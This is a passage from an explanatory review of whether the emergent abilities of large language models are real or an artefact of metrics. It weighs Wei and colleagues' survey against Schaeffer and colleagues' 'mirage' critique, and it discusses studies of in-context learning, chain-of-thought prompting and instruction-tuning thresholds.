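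Analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding had the highest shares. Only two of these are types of reasoning, and the shares for logical and causal reasoning were not especially high. Arithmetic and mathematics had fairly low shares, which surprised the researchers because some of the first known jumps were in arithmetic. They concluded that there were no clear trends.

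A weak trend could have gone undetected because most keywords had fewer than twenty tasks. For a keyword with only five, reclassifying one task changes the share by 20 percentage points. The flat tasks were easier to explain. Eight of the 13 visual reasoning tasks were flat, as expected for models trained on text. Flat curves were also common for tasks that involve long inputs, computer code or many steps.

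### The missing sizes

The wide gap between the two largest GPT-3 models is not unusual. For each case, the table below shows the largest model that scored near random, the next model tested in the same family, and how many times more training compute the second model used.

| Test | Family | Last near random | First above random | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 2-fold |
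| Three-digit arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion | 68 billion | 5-fold |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9-fold |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 14-fold |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43-fold |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43-fold |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 66-fold |

On the survey's charts, Gopher's scores stay level up to 7.1 billion parameters and are much higher at 280 billion, with no models in between. The full Gopher scored 60 per cent on MMLU, about 35 points more than the 7.1-billion-parameter model. If accuracy rose by the same amount with every doubling of compute across the gap, each doubling added some 6 or 7 points, and a dozen intermediate models would have shown a steady climb. The published scores are equally consistent with all 35 points coming within a single doubling.

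Among the smaller Gopher models, training compute grew 17-fold between 417 million and 7.1 billion parameters, but the average MMLU score stayed close to the level of random guessing. So the curve must bend somewhere, and a straight line through these models would have given a bad forecast of the largest model's score.

The narrowest gap in model size in the table, between the GPT-3 models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, also has the least impressive jump. One example doesn't establish a rule, but this is what we would expect if some of the jumps were gradual improvements that looked sudden because no models of intermediate size were tested.

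### Data, training and hindsight

Models from different families differ in more than scale, as PaLM 62B showed. Even within a family, the amount of training data may change along with model size. LaMDA's developers trained the 29-billion model on 132 billion tokens, the 68-billion model on 292 billion and the 137-billion model on 674 billion. Chinchilla's largest model trained on nearly seven times as much text as the 7.1-billion model with which the survey compares it. One therefore can't credit the improvement to model size alone, though this is no objection if scale is measured by training compute. GPT-3 and PaLM allow a better comparison because every model in each family trained on the same number of tokens. Gopher comes close, with 300 billion tokens for the smaller models and 325 billion for the largest.

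The charts also show only one training run at each model size, so readers can't tell how much a score would have changed if the developer had trained the same model again.

Wei and colleagues chose their eight charts after the results were known, because the charts showed emergence. When researchers search many noisy curves for jumps, they will find some that are due to luck. Suppose that the 210 tasks each had 100 questions with four options, and that a model guessed every answer. It would still score 35 per cent or more on about three of the tasks. Luck could not explain all 67 emergent tasks, but it could explain a few, particularly those with few questions. One of the 67, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions, and the survey warns that the task's curve may be noisy.

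Choosing cases with hindsight is a bigger problem for claims about frequency. The eight charts show that scaling curves of this shape exist, but not how common they are among all the tasks a model might learn. The count of 67 is better evidence of frequency because it comes from a search of the whole benchmark, but the benchmark is weighted towards hard tasks.

Berti and colleagues argue that a steep curve of test scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Philip Anderson's sense. They would want evidence that the network had reorganised internally, so that some simpler mechanism now explained the behaviour. They count 137 abilities in the survey's catalogue and say that most remain untested by this standard. The standard is much more demanding than the definition Wei and colleagues used, so a failure to meet it would not contradict the survey. But their argument is a reason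 not to read a jump in a score as a sudden change inside the model.

### Comparisons within one family

The most reliable results come from model families whose members were all trained on the same amount of data. Eight GPT-3 models were each trained on 300 billion tokens, and only the largest could usually add three-digit numbers. Among the PaLM models, which were also trained on equal amounts of text, only the 540-billion-parameter model clearly beat guessing on Word in Context. These comparisons don't depend on where the threshold lies or how steep the curve is between the tested sizes. They meet the survey's one-line definition of emergence if an ability counts as "absent" when the model fails the test.

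According to a 2024 Quanta Magazine report, nobody disputes that sufficiently large models can complete tasks that smaller ones cannot. The Stanford researchers who called emergence a mirage accept that models become more capable as they grow, but they attribute the sudden jumps in the curves to the choice of metric and, in some cases, to tests with too few questions.

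## Scoring the same answers with different metrics

Wei and colleagues warned in 2022, before the Stanford critique, that scoring long answers by exact match could make a series of small improvements look like a sudden jump. They ran two tests to see how much of the emergence in their survey this could explain.

### Loss and partial credit

Wei and colleagues first tested six BIG-bench tasks that they considered emergent for LaMDA. Three require a written answer: modified arithmetic, unscrambling words, and transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA). The other three are multiple-choice. On all six, LaMDA models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP scored close to random. Wei and colleagues then calculated the same models' cross-entropy loss on the correct answers. A flat loss would mean that the small models were not improving at the tasks, while a falling loss would mean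 that they were improving in a way the usual scores missed.

The loss fell on all six tasks. On the written tasks it also had an "elbow", a bend at the scale where the usual scores rose sharply. Wei's later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, describes a large kink in the loss for IPA transliteration and a somewhat smoother curve for modified arithmetic. The kink is hard to explain if exact match alone causes the jumps, because a loss that follows a power law falls fast at first and then more slowly with each doubling of compute, so it should not suddenly speed up.

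LaMDA is a poor choice for settling the matter, though. Its performance on these tasks began to rise sharply at about the size where its developers more than doubled the training data, so the extra data could have caused the rise.

For the second test, Wei and colleagues took three tasks with written answers and applied every metric that BIG-bench provides for them. These included BLEU and ROUGE, which score an answer by the words it shares with a reference answer, and BLEURT, which uses a trained language model to rate how similar the two texts are. All of the metrics give partial credit, yet the jump remained under every one. The researchers concluded that exact match is at best an incomplete explanation. They added that many of the jumps in their survey come from multiple-choice tests, where small errors can't add up over a long answer.

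### Better loss without better answers

On multiple-choice tasks, a falling loss is weaker evidence of hidden progress than it seems. When Wei and colleagues plotted the loss for the right and wrong options, both fell as the models grew, and accuracy rose substantially only at the scale where the two curves separated. Both losses could fall because the larger models gave less extreme probabilities.

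Two hypothetical models can only guess on a test with two options per question. The first overconfidently gives one option a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, but the option given 0.99 is right only half the time. The second gives each option 0.5.

| Invented model | Accuracy | Cross-entropy loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident guesser | 50% | 2.31 | 0.49 |
| Cautious guesser | 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 |

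The second model scores much better on both continuous metrics, but it is no better at identifying the right answers. A smooth improvement among small models could therefore come entirely from lower confidence in their guesses.

Loss on written answers can also fall before a model gets better at the task. A model that chooses at random among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 per token. If it learns that the answer to a sum consists of digits, and chooses at random among the ten of them, its loss drops to 2.3 before it has learned any arithmetic. Learning the form of an answer is progress, and perhaps a necessary step, but it is little help in predicting when the model will be able to add.

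### From a smooth loss to a steep curve

Schaeffer and colleagues turned the suspicion about metrics into a formula. They suppose that a model family's loss per token on a task falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss = (N / c)^α

where c is a constant and α is below zero. They use the power law only as an illustration and don't require this exact form. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p of the correct token,

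p = exp(−(N / c)^α)

Now suppose the answer has L tokens, each of which is right with probability p regardless of the others. Exact match requires all of them to be right, and token edit distance counts the wrong ones (ignoring missing and surplus tokens), so

exact match ≈ p^L

edit distance ≈ L × (1 − p)

In an appendix, the researchers derive the first formula using a step that they say "would make most mathematicians cry", but the formula follows directly if the tokens are independent. The appendix also defines ε as the error rate but mistakenly gives the edit distance as L(1 − ε) instead of Lε. The version in the main text is correct.

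For an answer of five tokens, the formulas give:

| Probability of each token (p) | Loss per token | Exact match | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 86% | 0.15 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one error per answer and adds 14 points to exact match. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 also removes one error but adds 42 points, three times as much.

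### How steep the loss must be

The formula can reproduce the best-known jump even if the loss falls smoothly with model size. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8 to 80 per cent between its two largest sizes, which corresponds to a fall in the total loss per answer from 2.53 to 0.22. A power law through these two points has an α of about −0.93 and predicts an accuracy of 0.002 per cent for the 2.7-billion-parameter model, which fits the near-zero scores of the small models.

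With an α of −0.93, doubling the parameters nearly halves the loss on addition. On ordinary text, Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of −0.076, at which halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues show how a smooth loss can turn into a steep curve, but their formula does not explain why the loss on addition should fall so much faster than the loss on ordinary text.

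Exact match is exp(−L(N / c)^α), so an answer of L tokens multiplies the loss by L. On a chart with a logarithmic scale for N, the number of parameters, a longer answer moves the whole curve to the right without changing its shape. If α is −0.93, a model needs 5.6 times as many parameters to be as accurate on five tokens as a smaller one is on a single token. Improvement on long answers looks more sudden because the shift brings the flat beginning of the curve into the range of sizes that researchers test. How fast the curve climbs after that depends on α, not on the length of the answer.

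The same reasoning applies to edit distance. Divided by L, it is the one-token curve turned upside down, so switching to this metric makes the improvement appear in smaller models. The improvement looks gradual if the tested models are already partway up the one-token curve. The formula is unreliable for very small models because it lets p fall to zero, whereas a model that guesses digits at random is right one time in ten.

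### Tests that are too small

A short test can miss a low success rate, as it would have done for the small models on the emoji film task. Schaeffer and colleagues call the smallest difference that a test can register its resolution, which is 1 divided by the number of questions. If each token of a five-token answer has a probability of 0.25, exact match is about 0.1 per cent. The chance that such a model gets nothing right in 100 questions is

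0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

so the chart will usually show zero. About 3,000 questions are necessary for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one correct answer. Scoring each token separately uses the data better, since 100 answers of five tokens contain 500 tokens to score, and a quarter of them would be right.

Having too few test questions makes the lower part of a curve look flatter than it is, but it can't create the rise that follows. Brown and colleagues used 2,000 three-digit additions, which was enough to detect an accuracy of 0.1 per cent most of the time. More questions would not have removed GPT-3's jump.

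Schaeffer and colleagues say a third cause of apparent jumps is having too few large models. A new metric or a longer test can't make up for the missing models.

### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored again

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family because anyone could query it. In March 2023, OpenAI offered four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The researchers asked these models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. They then scored the same outputs with more than one metric.

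Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then rose sharply. Under token edit distance, the researchers report smooth and predictable improvement. Edit distance increased roughly in proportion to answer length, as the formula predicts.

They also generated more test questions and measured exact match again. All four models now scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer. This is good evidence that the smaller models could sometimes do the sums, but too rarely to score above zero on a short test.

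The evidence for smoothness is thinner, because it rests on four models and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next.

Berti and colleagues found irregularities in the re-scored charts, even under edit distance. They also object that the chart with extra test data has a logarithmic vertical axis, which gives the step from 0.1 to 1 per cent the same height as the step from 10 to 100. On some of the longer answers, accuracy still rises from below 10 per cent for the smaller models to nearly 100 for the largest. A logarithmic axis is the right choice for showing that small models sometimes succeed, but it makes the size of the last improvement hard to judge, so the objection is sound on that point. Berti and colleagues add that the critique calls the match between formula and data "qualitative" and offers no error bounds or statistical tests.

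They also object to edit distance itself, which measures how many digits the model got right, not how close its answer is to the correct number. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that writes 2724 has only one wrong token, but it is off by 7,000. Quanta Magazine defends partial credit by pointing out that 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. That is true, but edit distance gives 978 the same credit as 376, because each has one wrong digit. This makes it a bad way to grade arithmetic, though it is a reasonable way to track progress towards a fully correct answer.

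### Counting the metrics in BIG-bench

For models they could not query, Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published results. Their reasoning was that a real change in a model should show up under any sensible metric, while an artefact should appear only under certain ones. They looked for jumps with a score that BIG-bench's organisers had devised:

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared differences between neighbouring models)

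The score is positive if the highest result comes from a larger model than the lowest result does. It is large when the total change is much bigger than the typical change from one model to the next.

Of the 39 metrics that BIG-bench's tasks preferred, at most five showed any sign of emergence. Because the score only suggests emergence, the researchers also used the list of cases that Jason Wei had labelled by hand. There, emergent abilities appeared under four metrics, and over 92 per cent of them under just two, the multiple-choice grade and exact match. (A news report, Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), puts the number of metrics at 29, which does not match the paper.)

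The strength of the first result depends on the cut-off for calling a score emergent. Berti and colleagues say the critique counts only scores above 100, though the paper's text gives no cut-off, and they argue that scores between 20 and 100 might also qualify. In their example, four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The total change, 85, divided by the median difference between successive models, 10, gives an emergence score of only 8.5, despite the obvious jump at the end.

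Lowering the cut-off would not fix the formula. Suppose five models score 5.0, 5.1, 5.3, 5.2 and 10 per cent. The final rise is under 5 points, but the emergence score is about 32 because the earlier differences are so small. That is higher than the score for the leap from 20 to 90. The emergence score depends mainly on how flat the curve was before the rise, which depends partly on how many small models the developer tested.

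The 92 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks used those two metrics. If they accounted for 92 per cent of all the results, jumps would be no more common under them than under the others. Some of the 39 metrics, such as "gender minority bias score", also seem from their names to have a very narrow use, so the absence of emergence under them may be due more to the few tasks they scored than to the metrics themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-bench often applies several metrics to one task, which helps, but a fair comparison would use the same task and models for every metric.

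They did make that comparison for LaMDA, whose outputs were available. They chose multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA seemed to have emergent abilities and replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared. According to Berti and colleagues, this covers only three tasks, and one of them, matching Swahili proverbs to English ones, did not look emergent even under the original metric. The Brier score also improves when an overconfident model becomes more cautious, and Wei and colleagues found that larger LaMDA models were more cautious on such tasks. The smooth curve could therefore reflect either a gradual gain in ability or growing caution followed by a more sudden gain. Separating the two would require measuring how well the models distinguish right options from wrong ones, independently of how confident they are.

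### A million combinations, or fewer

Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that some jumps are due to chance. They estimate that BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, for a total of roughly 10⁶ combinations. The multiplication is wrong:

220 × 40 × 10 = 88,000

This is closer to 10⁵. Even 88,000 is probably far too high, because the paper elsewhere counts 39 preferred metrics across the whole benchmark, and few tasks could use them all.

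The error weakens the argument but does not refute it. Suppose noise produces a convincing jump in one curve out of 1,000. A million curves would then contain 1,000 false jumps, and 88,000 curves would contain 88. With one metric per task, there would be only 2,200 curves and about two false jumps, far too few to account for the 67 emergent tasks in the survey.

### Jumps in vision models

If a metric can create a jump, researchers should be able to produce one on purpose. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with image models because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden new abilities in them.

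The researchers first trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. As the networks grew, the average squared error of the reconstructions fell smoothly. They then defined a new metric, the share of images whose error was below a fixed cut-off. With a suitable cut-off, the score stayed near zero for the smaller networks and rose steeply for larger ones, much like a published curve for a BIG-bench task on the periodic table.

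Boaz Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares this kind of effect to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero until they can jump almost a metre, and then rises quickly.

The other two experiments used a stricter kind of exact match. Networks that classify handwritten characters improved gradually when each image was scored separately. The researchers then gave credit only if a network classified every image in a set correctly, and the gradual curve became steep. With sets of three images, an accuracy of 50 per cent per image becomes 12.5 per cent per set, and 90 per cent becomes about 73 per cent.

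These experiments prove that a harsh metric alone can produce the familiar curve from gradual learning. The language models' curves may still have arisen differently, because a real jump would have the same shape. The researchers chose the cut-offs and the set sizes to get a jump after seeing the smooth curves, whereas the creators of most language tests chose exact match because it is the natural way to mark an answer.

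### Partial credit can be harsh too

The critics still have to explain why the jumps in Wei and colleagues' second test remained when answers could earn partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit, are also sharp metrics, meaning that scores can jump even when a model improves gradually.

BLEU measures the proportions of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the answer that also appear in a reference text, and takes the geometric mean of the four. If each word is independently right with probability p, about p^n of the sequences of n words will match. The geometric mean of p, p², p³ and p⁴ is p^2.5, so BLEU exaggerates errors about as much as exact match does on an answer of two or three tokens. The score is 18 per cent when p is 0.5 and 77 per cent when p is 0.9.

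BLEU can be even harsher on short texts, because the whole score is zero if any of the four proportions is zero. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of the phrase "hello there general", which scores zero even against an identical reference because three words cannot contain a four-word sequence.

For ROUGE, they rely on simulations of one variant, whose score drops sharply when the error rate per token rises from 5 to 10 per cent. This variant can combine matching words from several reference texts, which favours models that make few mistakes. The explanation is much weaker for tasks with only one reference text, because there is nothing to combine.

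Their reply is therefore convincing for BLEU and less so for ROUGE, but it does not cover BLEURT or the kink in the cross-entropy loss for IPA transliteration, which involves no partial-credit metric. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, made a broader version of this point to Quanta Magazine. He praised the critique for breaking tasks into their components, but said that discontinuities remain in the literature even for one-step predictions and continuous metrics.

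### Errors that come together

The formula p^L assumes that tokens succeed or fail independently. A model that forgets to carry a 1, for instance, may get several digits wrong at once. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the assumption is false, but say the results still resemble the published curves.

The way errors are distributed across answers can greatly affect exact match. If an answer has five tokens, each right 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, 59 per cent of answers are fully correct. The figure is 90 per cent if all the errors fall in the same answers, and 50 per cent if no answer contains more than one error. When every answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, exact match equals the per-token accuracy, p, and edit distance would show the same jump. Changing the metric can therefore smooth the curve less when errors are more clustered.

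For a single question, however, multiplying the token probabilities gives the exact chance that the model will write the whole answer when it samples at random. The tokens need not be independent, because the loss on each one already takes the earlier correct tokens as given. The error comes from averaging the loss over questions of different difficulty. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.0001. Its average accuracy is about 50 per cent, but its average loss per answer is 4.6, which the formula would convert to an accuracy of 1 per cent. Fitting a curve to each question separately avoids this error, as Hu and colleagues did in the more elaborate of their two forecasts for the emoji films.

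### Which score people care about

Wei accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric but argues that they can still matter. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants the exact answer, 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but he considers giving it partial credit arbitrary and unhelpful when testing whether a model can add.

The objection is stronger for long chains of reasoning, where one mistake can ruin everything that follows. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes 20 steps without error in 12 per cent of cases, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time does so in 82 per cent. That difference makes the second model useful most of the time to someone who needs the final answer, whereas the first is nearly useless. Barak therefore argues that not all emergent abilities are a mirage, even though he finds the re-scored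 curves persuasive. Many real tasks require success at several things at once, and often nobody knows how to divide such a task into simpler, predictable parts before a model has solved it.

None of this directly contradicts the critique. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues do not forbid harsh metrics or say that continuous ones are always better. They argue that an ability should not be called emergent for being unpredictable if a continuous metric would have let people predict it. They recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, and larger tests for researchers who prefer exact match.

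It is unclear whether the continuous metric would have given a warning. In his blog post, Wei agrees that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if it predicted the score people care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any did. In his own survey, cross-entropy loss had improved among the small models but did not show where accuracy would begin to rise sharply. Forecasting that point would also require knowing what value of the smooth metric corresponds to useful accuracy. Multiple-choice tests are harder still to forecast, because the result depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

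Wei also rejects the suggestion that the jumps look sharp only because there are too few models. He grants that accuracy might rise smoothly if developers trained every intermediate size. But he argues that scores would still stay flat up to some point and then climb, and that nobody could predict from the flat part where the climb would start. He thus defends the claim that the jumps are unpredictable but gives up the claim that they are sharp, which the published model sizes are too far apart to establish anyway.

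A metric can also be continuous and still give a whole answer a bad score for one bad token. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scores an answer by the loss on its worst token. For 317 + 456, the sum used earlier to compare metrics, this loss improves from 0.92 to 0.69 when exact match goes from 0 to 1. Even without a threshold, the results of separately trained addition models fell into two clusters under this metric.

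### How far the critique goes

Schaeffer and colleagues worded their critique more carefully in the conference version than in the preprint. In a caption in the May 2023 preprint, they wrote that the researcher's metrics create emergent abilities, "not fundamental changes in model family behavior". In the conference version, they argue instead that the choice of metric can explain the observations without requiring a fundamental change in the models. This claim is easier to defend, because showing that one explanation is sufficient does not rule out another. The final version won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine learning conference.

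*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* argues that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but it explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have them. The researchers acknowledge that they could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, and that the best metric may depend on human preferences. They knew of no study on whether people judge answers by a threshold. If people do, a harsh metric might describe a user's experience better than a smooth one.

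Schaeffer and colleagues also allow for rival explanations. The power law for the loss may have a break, so that the model really does begin to improve faster at some scale. Language may also consist of many separate skills that networks learn one by one, which would make a large model more likely to have every skill a particular task requires. The researchers accept that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly while others seem to jump only because of the metric.

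Schaeffer went further in public, telling Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He also said that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The experiments do not support that much confidence, because the researchers did not forecast a larger language model's performance before testing it. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper does not explain how to predict when abrupt improvements will appear or which metrics will show them, so in this sense the abilities are still unpredictable.

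Changing the metric is one of several ways to check a claimed jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also recommends separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompt, and removing the solved examples from it. The last two matter because some of the model's apparent ability may depend on help from the prompt.

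## Experiments on prompting and instruction tuning

The survey's eight charts all show results from few-shot prompting. To do well, a model needs some knowledge of the task and the ability to infer what to do from the solved examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. When a larger model suddenly succeeds, either of these may have improved. On the emoji film task, for instance, adding one solved example raised the largest PaLM model's score far more than GPT-3's.

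### Removing the examples

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effects of solved examples and of instruction tuning. According to Berti and colleagues, they tested four families of models (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Instruction tuning is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, such as "Translate this sentence into French". A tuned model can often do a task without any examples, so the researchers also needed base models, which have not had this training.

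Without solved examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One exception, Hindu Knowledge, mainly requires recalling facts. The other, Nonsense Word Grammar, tests knowledge of the formal rules of language rather than reasoning. Lu and colleagues concluded that supposedly emergent abilities "result from a combination of in-context learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge".

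Unlike base models, instruction-tuned models can solve tasks without examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning teaches a model to use in-context learning implicitly, so that an instruction can replace a set of examples. This part of their explanation is less certain, because removing the examples shows only that base models need them.

A base model may also fail at a task even if it has the skill, because it may continue a bare question with another question instead of an answer. Solved examples in the prompt may teach the model how to do the task, or they may only show it that an answer should come next.

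### Does tuning add abilities?

Three of the same researchers, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, tested the idea about tuned models more directly in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025). They instruction-tuned 90 models based on LLaMA-2 (7 or 13 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). The tuned models' scores without examples correlated significantly with the base models' scores with examples. On six BIG-bench tasks, three of which the survey had classed as emergent, the tuned models solved nothing that the base models could not solve with examples.

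Both kinds of model also did worse when the researchers changed the labels "Premise" and "Hypothesis" in a logic task to "Input 1" and "Input 2". The logic was the same, so the models were probably relying partly on familiar words from their original training.

A correlation is weak evidence that tuned models use in-context learning, because it would also appear if some tasks were harder than others. The BIG-bench result is more informative, but it covers only six tasks and fairly small models. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also say that fears of language models as an existential threat are overstated, which is far more than these experiments can support.

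*Exploring the Relationship between In-Context Learning and Instruction Tuning* (2023) examines the network's internal states. Solved examples and instruction tuning led to similar states, as the idea of implicit in-context learning would predict. In LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters, however, the states were also similar when the untuned model received only an instruction. The larger model may already have been able to interpret the task, in which case the examples and the tuning added little.

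### Has the jump only moved?

If learning from examples is itself an ability that appears with scale, the account given by Lu and colleagues still contains a jump, now in that ability. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tests this with examples that contradict what a model already knows. In one experiment, every example had the wrong label, such as "negative" for a favourable film review. The researchers still marked the answers against the true labels, so a model that learned from the examples would score well below 50 per cent, and one that ignored them would keep its usual score.

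When the labels were reversed, small models' scores barely changed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, which means it had learned the reversed labels. GPT-3 fell only to about the level of guessing, even at 175 billion parameters, so the researchers counted every GPT-3 model as "small". This makes their claim that only large models can follow reversed labels partly circular. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002, so its success may have come from better training rather than size.

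PaLM gives a cleaner comparison because its three sizes had the same training data. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced meaningful labels with "foo" and "bar", so a model could learn what the labels meant only from the examples. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored near random at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above random at 540 billion. On hate speech detection, the rise came between 8 and 62 billion. Even small models beat guessing on some easier tasks, such as judging film reviews.

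For at least some tasks, then, the jump in performance reflects a jump in the ability to learn from examples. The PaLM results show that the scale at which this ability appears depends on the task, so forecasters can't use a single threshold to predict many jumps. *Agentic Large Language Models* says that in-context learning originally emerged at around 100 billion parameters, but Bigoulaeva and colleagues used it in models with 7 and 13 billion, so that scale can't be a general requirement.

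The philosopher Vladimír Havlík rejects the distinction in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*. He argues that a network does nothing without an input and that solved examples are just another input, so whatever the model does with them is its own ability. This is a good objection to calling the abilities illusory, but the experiment is still useful because predicting an ability requires knowing whether it depends on examples.

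Berti and colleagues object that newer models have made Lu and colleagues' findings less relevant, citing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 96.4 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But Lu and colleagues were asking where such abilities come from, and a high score from a model that has had a great deal of further training does not show that.

### Writing out the steps

A prompt can also change the scale at which an ability appears. In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples in the prompt include the reasoning that leads to each answer, and the model writes out its own reasoning before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only a final answer. When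 the example included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered correctly.

Chain-of-thought prompting improved scores only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than they did with ordinary examples. The method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, the hardest of the five sets of maths problems, but it helped very little or lowered scores on problems that need only one step.

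When the prompt led the model to write a row of dots before its answer, it did only about as well as with ordinary examples, so writing more text was not enough to produce the benefit. Putting the reasoning after the answer gave about the same result. The model therefore seems to benefit from writing the intermediate results before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues also read 50 of the correct solutions by LaMDA's 137-billion-parameter model and found sound reasoning in all but two.

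"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) treats a technique as emergent if it fails to help, or does harm, until models reach a certain scale. It puts the threshold for chain-of-thought prompting at about 10²³ FLOP, based on a LaMDA model with 68 billion parameters. The next smaller LaMDA model tested had 8 billion, so the threshold could lie anywhere between those sizes.

A threshold of this kind also doesn't require a sudden change in the model. The technique starts to help at the scale where accuracy with written steps overtakes accuracy without them, which can happen even if both rise smoothly. Suppose a problem takes four steps and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. As a model's accuracy on each step rises gradually from 40 to 80 per cent, its accuracy on the whole problem rises from about 3 to 41 per cent. If its accuracy without written steps rises from 5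 to 15 per cent over the same range, the technique goes from harmful to very helpful.

Training can lower the threshold much further than prompting. In another experiment in the survey, researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write the intermediate steps of eight-digit additions on a "scratchpad". This helped models with as few as 40 million parameters and about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, over a thousand times less than chain-of-thought prompting needed for maths problems. Addition is a much narrower task, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they do show that there is no single scale at which writing out the steps starts to help.

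A flat scaling curve may also depend on the prompt. Wei, Wang and colleagues point out that with ordinary few-shot prompts, performance on reasoning tasks often improves little as models grow. The survey sorted BIG-bench tasks by their few-shot results, so some of its 45 flat tasks may have been flat only with that kind of prompt.

### A threshold for instruction tuning

The survey lists a separate threshold for instruction tuning, based on *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* by Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021). They tuned a 137-billion-parameter version of LaMDA on more than 60 datasets, leaving out the kinds of task they would test it on. Without solved examples, the tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

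They then repeated the tuning on models of other sizes. It improved performance on new kinds of task at 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened it at 8 billion and below. They suggested that learning about 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity, leaving none for a general ability to follow instructions.

A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced T0, a model with only 11 billion parameters that could do new tasks from instructions. According to *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023), it outperformed models up to 16 times its size on many standard datasets. The survey presents T0 as an example of further research making an ability available to smaller models. T0's predecessor, T5, learned by filling in missing text, whereas LaMDA learned to predict the next token. T0 has an encoder, which processes the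 whole input, and a decoder, which writes the answer. The survey notes that models with an encoder usually do better after fine-tuning.

However, T0's success does not prove that the threshold fell, because nobody had tested a LaMDA model between 8 and 68 billion parameters, and one with 11 billion might have succeeded too. Measuring scale by compute leaves the same gap. The survey puts an 11-billion-parameter T5 model at 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, between the 7 × 10²¹ of the LaMDA model that failed and the 1.3 × 10²³ of the one that succeeded.

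Later models provide better evidence. In the "foo" and "bar" experiment, instruction tuning improved the 8-billion-parameter PaLM by 9.6 percentage points, bringing it almost level with the untuned 62-billion-parameter model. The smaller PaLM is the same size as the LaMDA model that tuning had harmed, and neither has a separate encoder. The tests differed, though, in that only PaLM's prompts included solved examples. The survey also mentions a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained partly on human feedback, that human raters preferred to much larger models.

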